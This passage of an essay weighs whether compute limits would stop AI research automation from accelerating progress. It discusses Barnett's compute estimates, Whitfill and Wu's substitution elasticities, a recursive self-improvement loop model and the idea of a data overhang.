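Extra researchers might also have worked on the wrong things. In the late 1990s, most newcomers to machine learning would have joined the majority, who were improving support vector machines and Gaussian mixtures. Faster researchers with the same opinions would have made faster progress on those methods, and an automated researcher trained on the papers of the day might well have favored them too. But the groups still working on neural networks were tiny, so in a field ten times the size, only a few of the extra researchers would have needed to join them to make a difference.

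### How much computing a discovery takes

Experiments might not have held researchers back much if most discoveries take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the original papers' experiments for 36 techniques used in two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques would have needed no more total compute than GPT-2's training in 2019, and about half no more computing capacity than eight H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Nine took almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although some of those needed many chips for testing.

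All the models in the 2017 transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly half as many as GPT-1. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These amounts of computation were much larger by the standards of the lag years, however, so a discovery that took little computing in 2017 could have been impractical eleven years earlier. A 2006 workstation would have needed more than a century to repeat the transformer experiments. Eight H100s do about 8 quadrillion operations a second, nearly 30 times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 2006, though the H100 figure is for less precise arithmetic.

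Barnett also counts only the compute the papers reported, which leaves out failed runs, the earlier work each idea built on, and later tests at full scale. But the reported compute probably exceeds the minimum needed, because researchers with less would have used it more carefully. The compute used in such papers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold. That could mean that ideas needing little compute are running out, or only that researchers use whatever compute they have.

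Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about small computers. They estimate that with 10¹⁶ operations, about four months' work for a 2001 workstation, ten years of new ideas might reduce the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of better chips. With the amounts of compute used in 2023, the same ideas reduced the compute needed by a factor of thousands. They infer that a shortage of compute makes good methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

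The two findings are compatible, because someone can invent a method with little compute and still need a lot to see that it matters. By 2017, compute budgets had grown enough that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM by Gundlach's figures, so a modest set of experiments could show its advantage.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and no more compute, how much more research would it get done? Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the formula

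*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *F* is research effort, *K* is the compute for research, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. A strong response to a change in relative price implies a high σ, and the estimate came out at 2.58.

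They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The largest models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

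Whitfill later gave a third figure in an online discussion. Better algorithms also make a given experiment cheaper, so the raw compute version had understated how much the price of experiments fell. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and got 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is too close to 1 to say whether the inputs are complements or substitutes.

The table shows how much the result depends on this number when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed. For simplicity, it gives the two inputs equal weight.

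| σ | Source of the estimate | Research effort is multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | Raw compute | about 330 |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, corrected for better algorithms | about 15 |
| 0 | Near-frontier experiments | 1 |

We can't tell from the data which row is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues' paper on feedback loops, discussed below, includes an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That would mean experiments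 used nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much, though the two sources may define the categories differently.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the main case that labour can substitute for compute. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this substitution is probably easier in AI research than economists have found it to be for inputs in other fields. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, also from Forethought, AI researchers expected experiments to be a bottleneck but thought that abundant AI labour could get significantly more out of each one through better design, better priorities and smaller runs. They guessed that progress might go 2 to 20 times faster.

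Smaller experiments help less than they seem to. If a run a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether compute eventually limits progress. For smaller experiments to change that, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Gundlach's warning about small tests makes that look difficult.

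Whitfill also suggests that σ might fall over time, in which case the speedup from automated research could fade after a while. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving research teams random compute budgets. This would isolate the effect of compute on research, much as Karpathy's rerun isolated the effect of newer methods on a digit network.

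### When better models speed up research

If AI models do part of the research, better models produce still better models, and the question is whether each round is larger than the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The loop has three steps:

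1. One extra point on the index raises research effort by some percentage, *x*.
2. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they assume that *x* per cent more effort eventually gives *x* per cent more efficiency.
3. More efficient algorithms raise the index. On past data, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The loop sustains itself if the last step returns more than the one point that started it, which requires *x* to be above about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues based their value of *x* on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the effect was roughly zero, so the gain is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each point returns about 0.6 of a point, so progress is faster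 than without AI help but doesn't accelerate by itself.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the effect is probably growing. The threshold is also uncertain. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure and their other assumptions, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already sustain itself. With Gundlach's estimate of 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent.

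An experiment on a contest like the speedruns described earlier suggests that AI agents find the easy improvements quickly and then struggle to find more. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents cut training time cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements by people cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent, and the returns to human work fell much more slowly.

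*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit that holds even with unlimited compute. If machines can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, research capacity can't exceed

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is the capacity of the human researchers alone, and σ, here below 1, measures how easily one research task replaces another. With σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 4, and automating nine tenths multiplies it by at most 100. So the last few tasks matter enormously, and the limit disappears only when nothing is left for people to do.

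Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a higher estimate of speed. It estimates that, with fixed compute, AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than now and possibly more than 10 times faster, but not 30 times faster without a major change of method.

Cunningham and colleagues point out in an appendix that nobody has much reason to look for algorithms that need computers nobody owns, and nobody could check that such algorithms work. That would explain why good methods tended to arrive soon after the machines that could run them. Optimists can also use this point to answer the compute argument. If computers stopped improving, researchers would turn to methods that get more out of small ones, as university laboratories do now, so past progress may understate what is possible with fixed compute. Researchers have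 changed direction in a similar way, on a small scale, in the contests with a fixed amount of text.

### Content overhang

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the possibility of a "content overhang", a stock of stored material that a system could suddenly use once it became capable enough. Wikipedia and the digitised books were an overhang of this kind before 2018. But researchers took several years to use them up, because they had to wait for larger computers at each step, from pretrained LSTMs to GPT-1 to GPT-3. Progress was therefore gradual, though the overhang let it continue for years without much new writing.

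The 1990s are a poor guide to how much is left to exploit. There were few researchers then, the methods that later succeeded were unpopular, and almost all the world's text was unused. The leading companies increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and they have already trained on most of the public text they can find. There are probably fewer easy ideas left for a larger workforce to find, and there is certainly less unused text.

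Video, which Morris guesses will be the next source of data, is the most obvious candidate for a new overhang. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points to another, which it calls "latent in the world": skills that exist in experts' heads or in finished software but that nobody has written down step by step. To capture these skills, companies pay former bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and have AI models rebuild existing programs.

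The essay distinguishes between more data of the same kind, better data, and data on skills the existing data doesn't cover. The need for more of the same is the least worrying, because researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. Better data gets harder to produce once models outperform the best people, since there are no experts left to copy. Forethought expects this to slow progress, but not to stop it from accelerating.

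The strongest argument for a large overhang starts from the fact that today's models need far more examples than people do. Forethought argues that if automated researchers found a method that learned from as few examples as a person does, it would work on ordinary jobs as well as in the data centre, much as the program that mastered chess could also master Go. A few months of messy records might then be enough to learn each job.

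Sceptics can reply that Wikipedia was already collected in a form that networks could read, while most of what a nurse or a machinist knows has never been recorded. For those jobs someone still has to collect the data, as Li did for ImageNet. There is also no method yet that can learn such a job from a few months of records, and Forethought warns that models won't have millions of articles and programs to learn new methods from, as they did for current ones. It also concedes that compute could stop the acceleration. If ideas work well only in ever larger training runs, algorithmic progress with fixed compute might be half as fast as its forecasts assume.
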